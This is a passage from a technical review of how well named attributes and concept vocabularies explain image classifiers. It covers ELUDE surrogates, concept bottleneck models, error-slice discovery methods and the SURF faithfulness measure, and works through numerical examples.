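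To study the remainder, Ramaswamy and colleagues keep these weights and add a second linear model that uses the network's activations f(x):

Σ_i CE(ŷ_i, W_A · A(x_i) + V · U · f(x_i))

The matrix U reduces the activations (512 in a ResNet-18) to a small number r of unnamed features. V gives each class a weight for each feature.

The order of the two fits matters. If the researchers fitted both parts together, the second could copy the network's final layer and leave the attributes with no weight, whether the vocabulary was sufficient or irrelevant. Fitting the attributes first prevents this, but it also gives them full credit for any information they share with the unnamed features. The Shapley value instead averages the attributes' contribution over both orders.

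A larger r lets the surrogate match more of the model's answers but leaves more features for a person to interpret. To choose r, Ramaswamy and colleagues first find the smallest number of unnamed features that can imitate the model without any attributes, then subtract the number of attributes in use. For a model that sorts scenes into 16 groups, this gave 32 − 29 = 3, but they chose eight because the results for individual groups levelled off there. The rule assumes that each attribute replaces one feature, and they suggest that their 29 attributes didn't capture some of the groups.

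The figure of 32 is puzzling because a linear model with 16 outputs never needs more than 16 features, one for each output. The fits with fewer features may therefore not have reached their best values. Eight features are also half the maximum such a model could need, which is a smaller reduction than the drop from 512 suggests.

Before fitting any attributes, Ramaswamy and colleagues compute a ceiling on how often a linear surrogate can agree with the network. The network was trained on Places365, a large set of scene photographs, but the attribute labels belong to ADE20K, a different set of about 20,000 images. Even a surrogate that uses all the activations may not match the network perfectly when fitted on ADE20K. The researchers therefore fit a linear layer from the full activations to the network's predictions and measure how often the layer's output matches those predictions on held-out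 images. If this ceiling is 78%, a vocabulary that reaches 75% leaves little for another linear surrogate to recover from the same images.

### How much the attributes recovered

The table gives the share of the model's answers that the surrogate matched.

| Model's task | Attributes alone | Ceiling | With unnamed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors or outdoors | 95.7% (6 attributes) | 97.7% | not needed |
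| 16 groups of scenes | 46.2% (29 attributes) | 78.0% | over 75% (8 features) |
| 200 bird species, concept bottleneck model | 29.4% | no figure given | over 80% (8 features) |
| 200 bird species, ordinary ResNet-18 | 26.6% | no figure given | over 80% (32 features) |

The surrogate's agreement with the model varied widely between scene groups. Among the images that the model assigned to "home or hotel", the surrogate returned the same group for 99.0%. The rate was 93.5% for commercial buildings and towns, 60.6% for water, ice and snow, and 40.2% for forests and fields. Five other groups had rates between 3% and 15%, and the remaining seven had 0%. The unweighted average across groups was only about 21%. The overall rate is higher because ADE20K contains many images of homes.

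The weights show how a group can end up at 0%. For indoor sports and leisure, the only attribute left with a weight was "sky", which counts against the group. With no attribute in the group's favor, the surrogate is unlikely to choose it over "home or hotel", where "bed" and "sink" are among the most important attributes.

Adding four unnamed features raised agreement to over 70%, and adding eight raised it to over 75%. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images that activated these features most and least, and recognised castle-like buildings, people eating, shop windows and golf courses among them. They also compared heatmaps for the unnamed part of the surrogate with those for the full network. The heatmaps for the unnamed part overlapped less with the labelled objects (6.5% on average, against 8.8%) and often focused on the edges of the image. This suggests that the attributes already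 accounted for some of the main objects' influence.

The attributes predicted the network's output less accurately when the researchers included all 365 scenes, even though they used the same 660 Broden concepts as Zhou and colleagues. The surrogate never predicted 46 of the 121 scenes that the network predicted more than 25 times. With 64 unnamed features added, it matched just over 70% of the network's predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that attributes explain less of a model as its task becomes more complex. Part of the decline may reflect the larger number of possible answers, which also makes guessing harder.

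The bird results are more surprising. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of attributes from an image and then predicts the class from those predictions alone, so attributes should explain it well. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one with 112 attributes, such as bill shape and throat color. A surrogate fitted to human labels for 112 attributes matched only 29.4% of the model's answers, 2.8 percentage points more than for an ordinary network. That difference is about 32 of the roughly 1,160 test images, so it is weak evidence that the bottleneck model relies more on the attributes.

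For each species, the researchers also compared the ten attributes with the largest weights in the surrogate and in the bottleneck model. On average, only two appeared on both lists. The reason may be leakage, in which attribute scores carry information that the human labels lack. In this experiment, f(x) is the bottleneck model's layer of attribute scores, so the eight unnamed features that raise agreement from 29.4% to over 80% are mixtures of those scores. The scores for attributes such as "throat color" or "bill shape" must therefore contain information beyond the human labels.

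The 29.4% also seems to conflict with *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which treats a set of 112 attributes for the same bird photographs as perfectly predictive of the species. The difference may come from the labels. If every bird of a species has the same labels, they can identify the species exactly. If annotators label each photograph separately, a wing hidden by a branch or a mistake about a color can change the labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't say which kind they used. With labels fixed by species, a good surrogate would match the model on every image the model gets right, so a result as low as 29.4% suggests either labels for individual images or a poor fit.

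### Whether to quote 46.2% or 59%

The result for the 16 scene groups could also be stated relative to the ceiling, as 46.2 / 78.0, or about 59%. This would avoid attributing all of the missing 53.8% to the vocabulary, since no linear surrogate fitted on these images could have reproduced some of the network's answers. By the same calculation, the indoor/outdoor surrogate reaches 98% of its ceiling.

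But 59% is a ratio of two match rates, not a share of any one set of predictions. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the surrogate with full activations matches the network on 78 and the one with attributes matches it on 46. All 46 may be among the 78, but as many as 22 could be outside, and the attributes would then recover only 24 of the 78, or 31%. The ceiling also depends on the probe dataset. A larger set of images might raise it, and the ratio could then fall even though the attributes predict the network as well as before.

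Neither figure is adjusted for the agreement that a rule without attributes would reach. If the network assigned 30% of the images to "home or hotel", always predicting that group would give 30% agreement. The attributes would then achieve (46.2 − 30) / (78.0 − 30), or 34%, of the possible improvement over that baseline. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so readers can't make this correction with the real numbers.

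The explained fraction is therefore 46.2%, and the ceiling of 78.0% should be reported separately. Ramaswamy and colleagues defend the low ceiling by comparing it with earlier methods. They cite 65.9% as the share that Zhou and colleagues could explain, but Zhou and colleagues report that figure as the share left unexplained.

### What a linear fit can miss

Critics can object that a linear surrogate may fail even when the attributes fully determine the answer. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, illustrate this with an XOR model, which answers "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. Suppose a linear surrogate gives the concepts weights w_1 and w_2, adds a constant b, and answers "yes" when the total is positive. It must answer "no" when neither concept is present, so b is zero or negative. It must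 answer "yes" when only one is present, so w_1 + b and w_2 + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w_1 + w_2 + 2b. Since b is not positive, w_1 + w_2 + b must also be positive, and the surrogate wrongly answers "yes" when both concepts are present.

Debot and Marra found the same problem in an experiment where models had to add two handwritten digits shown in images. The digits fully determine the sum, yet most models with a simple, readable final step either relied on unnamed information to give accurate answers or did without it and were inaccurate.

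Other choices in ELUDE also lower the score. The penalty on weights left only 29 of 112 attributes in use for the scene groups, so the 46.2% reflects a short explanation more than the whole vocabulary. A label of 0 or 1 doesn't record whether a bed fills the photograph or is just visible through a door. The group "mountains, desert and sky" had a rate of 0%, although "mountain" was on the list and kept a weight. The fit, or the small number of such images, seems a more likely cause than a missing word.

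Ramaswamy and colleagues chose a linear surrogate and prefer yes-or-no labels because they want people to understand the explanation. That is a good reason to present a linear explanation to a user, but the vocabulary may still contain information that the linear fit misses. A researcher could fit a decision tree to the same labels, test it on new images and report both results. ADE20K also outlines its objects, so she could replace "bed: yes" with the share of the image that the bed covers and still rely only on human labels. Without such comparisons, 46.2% is best read as a minimum for what the 112 attributes can recover.

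### Missing labels and features without names

The remainder can include the network's responses to things that people have a word for but nobody labelled, such as a bowling alley, and its responses to patterns that correspond to no human concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the second kind, their residual might not disappear even with a vast list of concepts.

More labels would fix the first problem but not the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest labelling the concepts that people recognise in the unnamed features and adding them to the attributes. Refitting the surrogate would then show how much of the remainder the new labels remove. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not do this, so their results don't show how much of the remainder people could name.

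Other research suggests that many of a network's features have recognisable content. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), raters judged whether the dimensions behind a VGG-16's similarity judgments reflected meaning, appearance or a mixture. They called only 8.57% unclear, close to the 7.35% for dimensions derived from human judgments. But it is easier to recognise that a dimension concerns appearance than to put it into words, and participants in Colin and colleagues' study often disagreed when they had to do the latter.

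In the bird experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues also found directions among the bottleneck model's unnamed features that corresponded to single species, including the rock wren and the scissor-tailed flycatcher. The attributes alone had recovered none of the model's answers for these species. Using "rock wren" to explain why a model answered "rock wren" only restates the answer. A more useful label would describe what distinguishes the bird from similar species.

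*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a clothing classifier that has an unnamed channel alongside its named concepts. The channel's output varied little for trousers, which could be identified from the concepts, and much more for shirts and T-shirts, which the concepts were not enough to distinguish from each other. The channel therefore seems to supply distinctions that the vocabulary lacks, and a person could probably describe at least some of them.

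Automatic labelling could fill such gaps cheaply, but it gives less reason to trust the labels. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examined labels from vision-language models, which relate images to text. They argue that random mistakes can cancel out when researchers learn a concept from many images, but consistent mistakes do not. If the labeller marks "clouds" whenever it marks "sky", the learned concept for "clouds" will partly represent sky. Someone who holds the strict view would want people to check automatic labels before counting the model behavior those labels recover as explained.

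### More recent measurements

The figures from Zhou and colleagues and from Ramaswamy and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because they describe ResNets and other networks of that generation. Nobody appears to have published a measurement like ELUDE's for the leading image models of 2025 or 2026. Colin and colleagues included newer models, such as DINOv3, but tested whether people could locate and describe features, not whether labels could predict the models' answers.

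The closest later measurement is probably Debot and Marra's. They study models that combine named concepts with an unnamed side channel, and compare each model's normal answer y with its answer ȳ when the side channel no longer depends on the image. Their score is the share of images for which the two agree:

SIS = (number of images with y = ȳ) / (number of images)

Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even those in the digit task that were flexible enough to compute the answer from the concepts and so did not need the side channel. Adding a penalty for relying on the side channel raised scores, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. A model that classified people in portraits as young or not reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it, and its largest weights shifted to concepts such as "gray hair". A large unnamed contribution can therefore reflect how researchers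 trained a model as well as what the vocabulary lacks. But the score uses concepts that the model predicts and applies only to models with a built-in side channel, so its values are not comparable with 46.2% or 29.4%.

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports a related result for a version of CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the model's accuracy was 59.5% with class names and descriptive phrases together, 55.3% with class names alone, and 15.5% with phrases alone. The named properties therefore contributed far less than one would infer from the combined score. This test also differs from ELUDE's measure, because a language model wrote the phrases from the class names without seeing the images, and the researchers compared CLIP's answers with the true labels.

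## The view that attributes must predict failures on new images

On a third view, a vocabulary should be trusted only if it can be used to predict where a model will fail on images that nobody has examined. People who debug a perception system, or decide whether it is safe to use, care mainly about the images it gets wrong. The measures discussed so far count agreement over all images, and a good model gets most of them right. Surrogate A in the invented pedestrian example was as accurate as its classifier but predicted none of the classifier's failures.

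The practical case for this view is that engineers act on such descriptions. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the example of a company that suspects its detector misses stop signs in snow. It might collect more snowy images or delay the launch in snowy regions. If the detector works just as well in snow, the effort is wasted, and retraining might make the detector worse elsewhere. Engineers can also check a prediction about errors without access to the model's activations.

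The view leaves out how a model reaches its correct answers. If a classifier recognises squirrels partly by the grass around them, the attribute "grass" won't predict any errors until someone tests the classifier on images of squirrels without grass.

### Measuring how well attributes predict errors

Let e be 1 for an image the model gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, and let Z be the image's attribute values. The simplest measure compares the error rate in a slice with the overall error rate. This shows how risky a condition is, but ignores how common it is. The explained fraction of the errors takes both into account:

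explained fraction = Var(E[e | Z]) / Var(e)

E[e | Z] is the error rate among images with the same attribute values. The fraction is 0 if every combination of attribute values has the same error rate, and 1 if the model is always wrong on some combinations and always right on the others.

A third measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), shows how well the attributes rank images by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

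Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show night scenes. The model gets 20 of these wrong, and 18 of the other 900. Its error rate is 20% at night, 2% otherwise and 3.8% overall. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), so

Var(e) = 0.038 × 0.962 = 0.0366

Var(E[e | Z]) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.02)² = 0.0029

The attribute "night" therefore explains about 8% of the error variance. It applies to 20 of the 38 errors (52.6%) and 80 of the 962 correct answers (8.3%). For a single yes-or-no attribute, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares, which is about 0.72 here.

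The detector is ten times as likely to fail at night, but night explains only 8% of the variance in its failures, because it gets most night images right and makes nearly half of its errors in other conditions. An engineer deciding whether a car may drive at night needs the 20% error rate on night images. If she claims to know when the detector fails, the 8% and the AUC of 0.72 are more relevant.

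She computed these numbers on images whose errors she already knows, and on such images adding attributes to the vocabulary never lowers R². If she divided the 1,000 images at random into 100 groups of ten, the groups would explain about 10% of the error variance by chance, more than "night" does. To test a vocabulary fairly, she has to estimate an error rate for each combination of attributes on one set of images, then compute R² on another set, using those rates to predict e.

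Suppose the predicted error rate is 20% at night and 2% otherwise, but the actual rate on new night images is 12%. The R² on the new images is then only about 0.01. The AUROC is still about 0.65, because it depends only on the ranking, and night images still have the higher error rate. A vocabulary can therefore identify the conditions where the model fails more often but estimate the failure rates poorly.

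To find out how predictable the errors are, a researcher could also train a second predictor on the model's own activations instead of the attributes, and test both on the same new images. If the attribute predictor has an AUROC of 0.72 and the activation predictor 0.74, the vocabulary captures most of what either can predict. If the activation predictor instead has an AUROC of 0.95, the vocabulary lacks something that distinguishes failures from successes. The attribute predictor could also score higher than the activation predictor, because a person may label a pedestrian as hidden when the activations contain no trace of him.

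Kuznietsov and colleagues trained a random forest to predict missed pedestrians. They used it only to rank attributes, but it could serve as the attribute half of this comparison. For ordinary photographs, the attributes would come from the ImageNet-X labels, in which people recorded properties such as pose, background and lighting for ImageNet images.

### Grouping the errors and then naming the groups

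Most image collections have no attribute labels, so researchers have developed slice discovery methods, which search for groups of images on which a model does badly. One family of these methods groups the images first, then looks for a name for each group.

Domino, probably the best known of these, represents each image by its embedding, a list of numbers from a vision-language model such as CLIP. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping groups. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, adapt Domino to chest X-rays and write the quantity it maximises as

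Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) × P(u_i | S_j) × [ P(y_i | S_j) × P(ŷ_i | S_j) ]^γ

Here u_i is the embedding of image i, y_i its true label, ŷ_i the model's prediction and S_j the j-th group. The first two factors favor groups of similar images. The bracket favors groups whose members share a true label and a prediction, which separates errors from correct answers, and γ sets the bracket's weight. Domino then looks for phrases whose embeddings are close to those of the group's images.

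Other methods in the family use different representations. Spotlight searches the tested model's activations for regions with many errors and leaves people to work out what the images in each region have in common. The failure-direction method trains a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate a model's errors from its correct answers, then describes the separating direction in words.

All these methods are weakest at naming the groups they find. A group in an embedding space may not correspond to one property, and the automatic descriptions can be useless. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites "a photo of setup by banana" as an example from earlier work.

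Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, try to avoid the problem by studying concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then the class. They argue that systematic errors in such a model must originate in its concept predictions. For each misclassified image, they calculate how much the class probabilities would change if someone set a concept to absent or present:

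T_i = (1 − ĉ_i) × KL(ŷ with concept i absent, ŷ) + ĉ_i × KL(ŷ with concept i present, ŷ)

Here ĉ_i is the model's predicted probability for the concept, and KL measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. Konforti and colleagues keep the concepts with the highest average T_i for each class, then group the errors by the model's scores for these concepts. To name a group, they find the concepts whose changes most affect which group an image belongs to.

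These names come from the model's own concepts, which is an advantage over descriptions from a separate language model. But T_i is high whenever a concept changes the answer, whether or not the change corrects it. A bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly and still choose the wrong class if the vocabulary doesn't distinguish that class from the right one. More importantly for prediction, the method groups only misclassified images. It may show that many errors involve "dark skin" and "asymmetry", but not how often the model is right on other images with the same concepts.

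### Labelling the attributes and then searching combinations

The second family of methods reverses the order. Researchers first give every image a set of attributes, then search the combinations for high error rates. Every slice has a name from the start, but the search can only find slices that the vocabulary can describe.

SliceLine, originally a method for tables of data, examines single attributes, then pairs, then larger combinations. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give its score for a slice S of a dataset D as

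score = α × (error of S − error of D) / (error of D) − (1 − α) × (|D| − |S|) / |S|

where |S| and |D| are the numbers of images. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. With the usual α of 0.95, the night slice in the example above scores 0.95 × 4.26 − 0.05 × 9, or about 3.6. A slice of ten images with five errors scores about 6.6, although it contains only 5 of the 38 errors and explains 6% of the error variance instead of 8%. SliceLine is therefore designed to find severe weaknesses, and its top slice need not be the one that accounts for the most errors.

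HiBug2 automates the labelling as well. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images, and then assigns a value for each attribute to every image. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the search drops any slice with fewer than ten images and every slice made by adding attributes to it, since adding an attribute can never make a slice larger. With four attributes per slice, the search ran about 510 times faster than trying every combination.

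Chen and colleagues count a slice as an error slice if the model's average performance there is at least 0.2 below its overall performance. Using three attributes per slice, they found 4,808 such slices for the detector YOLOv8 and 2,014 for another detector, CO-DINO, on cars and pedestrians in the KITTI driving images. For three classifiers that distinguish five kinds of bear, the counts ranged from 384 to 1,086.

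These counts are poor evidence of how much a vocabulary explains. The slices overlap, so one missed pedestrian may appear in hundreds of them, and some slices will qualify by chance. A classifier with 78% accuracy, about that of the ResNet-18 in their bear experiment, will get five or fewer right in roughly 5% of randomly chosen groups of ten. If a search covered 10,000 slices of that size and the model had no real weakness on any of them, about 500 would still qualify. This happens much less often with larger slices. Chen and colleagues also remove a slice if the model does better on it than on a broader slice, but this doesn't eliminate the effect of chance.

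### Tests of discovered slices

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can turn discovered groups into correct predictions. They ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on an object detector for everyday photographs. They then showed 40 of the resulting image groups to 15 participants, along with random samples of the detector's failures for comparison. The participants described where they thought the detector did badly, producing 180 hypotheses.

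To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that resembled the description, confirmed up to 40 matches by hand, and measured the detector's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if this accuracy was lower than the detector's accuracy on the whole object class by more than a chosen margin, such as 20 percentage points. Participants formed correct hypotheses more often with the two discovery methods than with random failures, but they were still sometimes wrong.

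A description that fitted most of the images in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted only a few. This can happen because a group of failures may consist almost entirely of snowy scenes even though the detector succeeds on most snowy scenes outside the group. Earlier researchers had often judged a discovery method by whether its groups were easy to describe, and this result undermines that test. Participants also often gave different descriptions of the same group. The check may have missed borderline cases, because a search by similarity favors images that clearly fit a description.

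Chen and colleagues came closer to testing predictions made in advance. To predict new error slices, they took known ones and replaced one attribute value with the most similar alternative, which might change "people lying down" to "people crouching." They also asked GPT to propose difficult attribute combinations without telling it anything about the model. The table compares the model's performance on the predicted slices with its overall performance.

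| Source of predicted slices | Image classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one attribute value | −7.6% | −34.5% | −64.6% |
| Proposals from GPT | −18.4% | −27.2% | −18.0% |

Both methods found conditions that were harder than average. GPT succeeded without seeing the model, which suggests that some conditions are hard for most models. The overlap among four detectors is consistent with this, since their worst tenths of slices overlapped by 86% on average, but the overlap among the three bear classifiers was only 31%. Averages over 20 to 100 predicted slices don't show how many errors occurred outside those slices, so they can't be used to calculate an explained fraction.

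Error slices can also guide the choice of new training images. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on 500 images chosen from its worst slices, and its average precision on a separate test set rose from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with 0.655 when they used 500 random images. The slices evidently captured weaknesses that persisted on new data, but an image can be useful for training even if its label doesn't explain why the model failed.

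Researchers can sometimes look for failures in conditions they have no photographs of. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen et al., 2023) studies classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. CLIP places matching images and sentences at a roughly constant offset from each other. If that offset is perpendicular to the directions in which images vary, a linear classifier trained on images tends to ignore it. Researchers can therefore give the classifier the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of a waterbird on land" and use its output to predict how it would classify such photographs. The paper tests this on datasets with known weaknesses, including one in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appeared on water. The method needs a classifier built on a shared space for images and text, so it can't be applied directly to an ordinary pedestrian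 detector.

More recent benchmarks test whether a method can recover weaknesses that researchers have already defined. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the errors that four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, made on more than 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers wrote 42 descriptions of recurring failures, half of them for detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions. The main score, Precision@10, takes the ten images or objects ranked highest for a slice and measures the share that belong to it.

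The researchers' own method scored 0.73 for detection, against 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted method that groups embeddings. It uses a language model to write full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model to score how well each object fits them. It keeps a description only if errors become more likely as the fit improves. Full descriptions have an advantage over lists of separate attributes, because "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" don't show which object hides the other.

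Its 102 descriptions also covered 90% of the expert slices, while HiBug2's 3,666 combinations covered 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged this comparison and had also helped write the 102 descriptions, so it may have favored them. The benchmark also can't measure what share of a detector's errors the slices explain. To keep the test clean, it replaces the detectors' predictions with the correct answers wherever an error falls outside the expert slices, so every remaining error belongs to a named slice.

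Liu and colleagues instead planted weaknesses in chest X-ray classifiers, for example by training on very few side views of enlarged hearts. For each kind of weakness, they trained 100 small classifiers and checked whether their version of Domino found the affected images. The table shows the average Precision@10 for some of the inputs they tried. The baseline is the share of all errors that have the planted attribute.

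| Input to the search | Misleading link with medical devices | Too few side views | Wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Metadata worked best for the missing side views because it records the direction from which each X-ray was taken, so the search's input already contained the right attribute. With wrong training labels, the image-only search did no better than the baseline. These figures are somewhat generous because Liu and colleagues allowed up to five groups per run and reported the one with the highest Precision@10, a choice that someone looking for an unknown weakness couldn't make.

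### Attributes from an operational design domain

Gannamaneni and colleagues start with attributes that safety engineers already use. They argue that a weakness is most useful if its description matches the system's operational design domain (ODD), because engineers can then relate it to the safety case and collect suitable data. Their list of pedestrian attributes draws on a published catalogue for automated driving and includes gender, age, skin color, clothing color, blur and size, with occlusion or "construction worker" added for some datasets.

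They cut each pedestrian out of the image and use CLIP to choose the best-fitting value for most attributes, such as "young" or "adult". They take size from the bounding box, and one dataset already has occlusion labels. SliceLine then searches for single attributes and pairs of attributes with high error rates. They remove small pedestrians before the search, partly because neither CLIP nor a person can label them reliably and partly because size would otherwise dominate the results. Removing them helps the search find less obvious weaknesses but also excludes many of the cases that Kuznietsov and colleagues found hardest for camera-based detectors.

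### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP's mistakes distort the error rates. If some pedestrians labelled "young" are adults, the error rate for that label is a mixture of the rates for both ages. Gannamaneni and colleagues separate the two using the labeller's precision, p, which is the share of images given the label that really have the attribute. The negative precision, n, is the share of images without the label that really lack the attribute. Let a be the observed error rate with the label and b the rate without it. The corrected error rate for images that have the attribute is

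corrected error = (a × n − b × (1 − p)) / (p + n − 1)

Suppose p is 0.80, n is 0.95, and the observed error rates are 0.20 with the label and 0.05 without it. Then

corrected error = (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.20) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.75 = 0.24

The corresponding rate for images without the attribute is 0.04. The labelled group contains both kinds of image, so its expected rate is 0.80 × 0.24 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.20, which matches the observed rate.

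The formula assumes that the tested model fails equally often on images with the attribute whether or not CLIP labelled them correctly, and likewise for images without it. This is doubtful when the same images are hard for both models. Suppose the tested model is a pedestrian detector, 200 of 1,000 pedestrians have an attribute, and CLIP recognises it in 160 of them. The detector misses 20% of those 160 but 60% of the 40 that CLIP mislabelled, perhaps because they stand in deep shadow. The true error rate for the attribute is then (32 + 24) / 200 = 0.28.

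Suppose the labeller also gives the label to 40 pedestrians who lack the attribute, and the detector misses 5% of all pedestrians who lack the attribute. The precisions are again 0.80 and 0.95. The observed error rates are 0.17 with the label and 0.0775 without it, and the formula gives about 0.19, which underestimates the risk by almost a third. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive extra terms for this dependence and report that it occurs in their experiments. They leave the terms out in practice because estimating them would take too much human labelling. For pairs of attributes, they also assume that mistakes about one are independent of mistakes about the other.

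In tests on invented tables of 200,000 rows, where the researchers knew the true weaknesses, the correction helped most when the labels were poor. The search then found many weak slices that it had missed with uncorrected rates, but it also returned some false ones. The corrected rates were close to the true rates or above them, and the researchers consider overestimates the safer error. But the invented data did not reproduce cases like the shadowed pedestrians.

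### The weaknesses found

The first real test used 202,599 celebrity portraits with existing human labels for attributes such as hats and beards. The model, a ViT-B-16 vision transformer, should have classified every image as a person. It did so for 94.4% of them, but often chose "artifact" when the person wore a hat. The seven highest-ranked slices all involved "wearing a hat", and they included the six worst slices according to the human labels.

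The corrected error rates were less reliable than the ranking. For women wearing hats, the observed rate was 38%, the corrected rate 61% and the true rate 69%, so the correction removed most of the bias. For people with hats and no beard, those rates were 33%, 69% and 51%, so the corrected rate was 18 points too high, while the observed rate had been 18 points too low.

The same portraits allow a rough comparison with methods that group errors without named attributes. The results below come from applying the formula for the explained fraction to the published slice sizes and error rates, with human labels for the named slice.

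| Slice or group | Images | Error rate | Share of all errors | Explained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a hat and not bald | 9,795 | 44% | 38% | 14% |
| Spotlight's top group | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 29% |
| Domino's top group | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 37% |

Spotlight's group comes from the model's own activations, but the gap between 14% and 29% doesn't necessarily show what the named slice lacks. Both Spotlight and Domino used the errors to form their groups, and all three figures were measured on the same images used in the search. A group made up of every error would explain 100% of the variance on those images without helping to predict errors on new ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues make a similar point about Domino, whose descriptions of its top group included "a photo of the vocalist person". Testing whether the advantage is real would require assigning new portraits to the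 groups before checking the model's answers.

The researchers then tested three models on street and railway images. The table shows the first slice they list for each model, with corrected error rates. The last column applies the same formula to those rates.

| Model and images | Overall error | Slice | Error in slice | Share of pedestrians | Explained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 5.7% | not blurry, partly hidden | 22.1% | 14% | 8% |
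| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | adult, dark skin | 10.5% | 9% | 6% |
| Panoptic FCN, RailSem19 | 64.4% | young | 86.6% | 25% | 7% |

Some of these rates are several times the average and would deserve attention in a safety review, but they account for only a small part of the error variance, as in the night images example. They also aren't predictions about new images. For Cityscapes and RailSem19, the researchers included training images to get enough pedestrians, and they didn't check the slices on a second set.

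The labels raise further doubts. All five of the worst slices for Faster R-CNN include "not blurry", and it would be odd if a detector missed sharp pedestrians more often than blurry ones. In a manual check of 60 examples per label, "not blurry" had a precision of only 0.48 and "blurry" had 0.71. The correction therefore divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which multiplies any observed difference between the two groups by about five. With so few examples, the precision of "not blurry" could easily be 0.06 higher or lower, which would put the multiplier anywhere from four to nearly eight.

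In an extreme case, the railway model's reported error rate for young people with dark skin is 100%, supposedly 46 percentage points above the average. But the average is 64.4%, so the corrected rate must have been about 110% before it was capped.

Better labels would fix such results, but they would not fill gaps in the ODD itself. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a method tied to an ODD can find only weaknesses that the ODD's attributes can describe, so they studied only missed pedestrians. Describing false alarms would require attributes that cover most of the other objects a detector might mistake for a person.

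## Whether a high score comes from the concepts or from the model fitted on top of them

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues and the agreement rate in ELUDE both depend on a surrogate that researchers fit to data. A flexible surrogate can recover a model's answers from almost anything that distinguishes the images. Suppose someone describes 1,000 images by 20 arbitrary yes-or-no facts, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than average. Twenty facts allow about a million combinations, so most images could have a combination of their own, and a surrogate could store the model's answer for each combination.

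Testing on new images shows whether a surrogate has memorised answers, but not whether it recovers the model's activations from arbitrary measurements. If the measurements preserve enough of the activations, such a surrogate will also be right on new images, regardless of what the measurements are called.

### A surrogate with nothing to fit

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose removing the fitted model. They study methods that discover concepts without labels and explain each class with a set of concept vectors and an importance for each vector. They call an explanation faithful if a surrogate can use it to reproduce the vision model's outputs. This is fidelity as defined here, with added restrictions on the surrogate. The surrogate should be simple, because it stands for the calculation a person would have to do to get from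 the explanation to the prediction, and it should use the importances, because otherwise errors in them would go unnoticed. The comparison should also cover every class, not only the predicted one.

Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), computes the logit for class i from the K concepts of that class:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik × c_ik(x)

Here c_ik(x) is the value of the k-th concept in image x, and α_ik is the importance that the explanation method reported for it. The formula adds the model's constant b_i to the sum, and none of its numbers come from fitting. It has the same form as the model's final layer, w_i · a + b_i. If a class has a single concept vector that points along w_i, and the concept's importance equals the length of w_i, the surrogate returns exactly the model's logit.

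SURF measures the error in logits and in probabilities:

SURF_MAE = (1 / NC) × Σ_x Σ_i |y_i − ŷ_i|

SURF_EMD = (1 / 2N) × Σ_x Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|

N is the number of images, C is the number of classes, and y_i and p_i are the model's logit and probability for class i. MAE is mean absolute error. EMD is earth mover's distance, here the amount of probability that must move between classes to turn the surrogate's class probabilities into the model's. EMD ranges from 0 to 1.

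Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 4, 0 and 0, and the surrogate gives them 1, 0 and 0. Both choose the first class. The logit error is 3 / 3 = 1. The model's probabilities are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the surrogate's are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the probability error is about 0.39.

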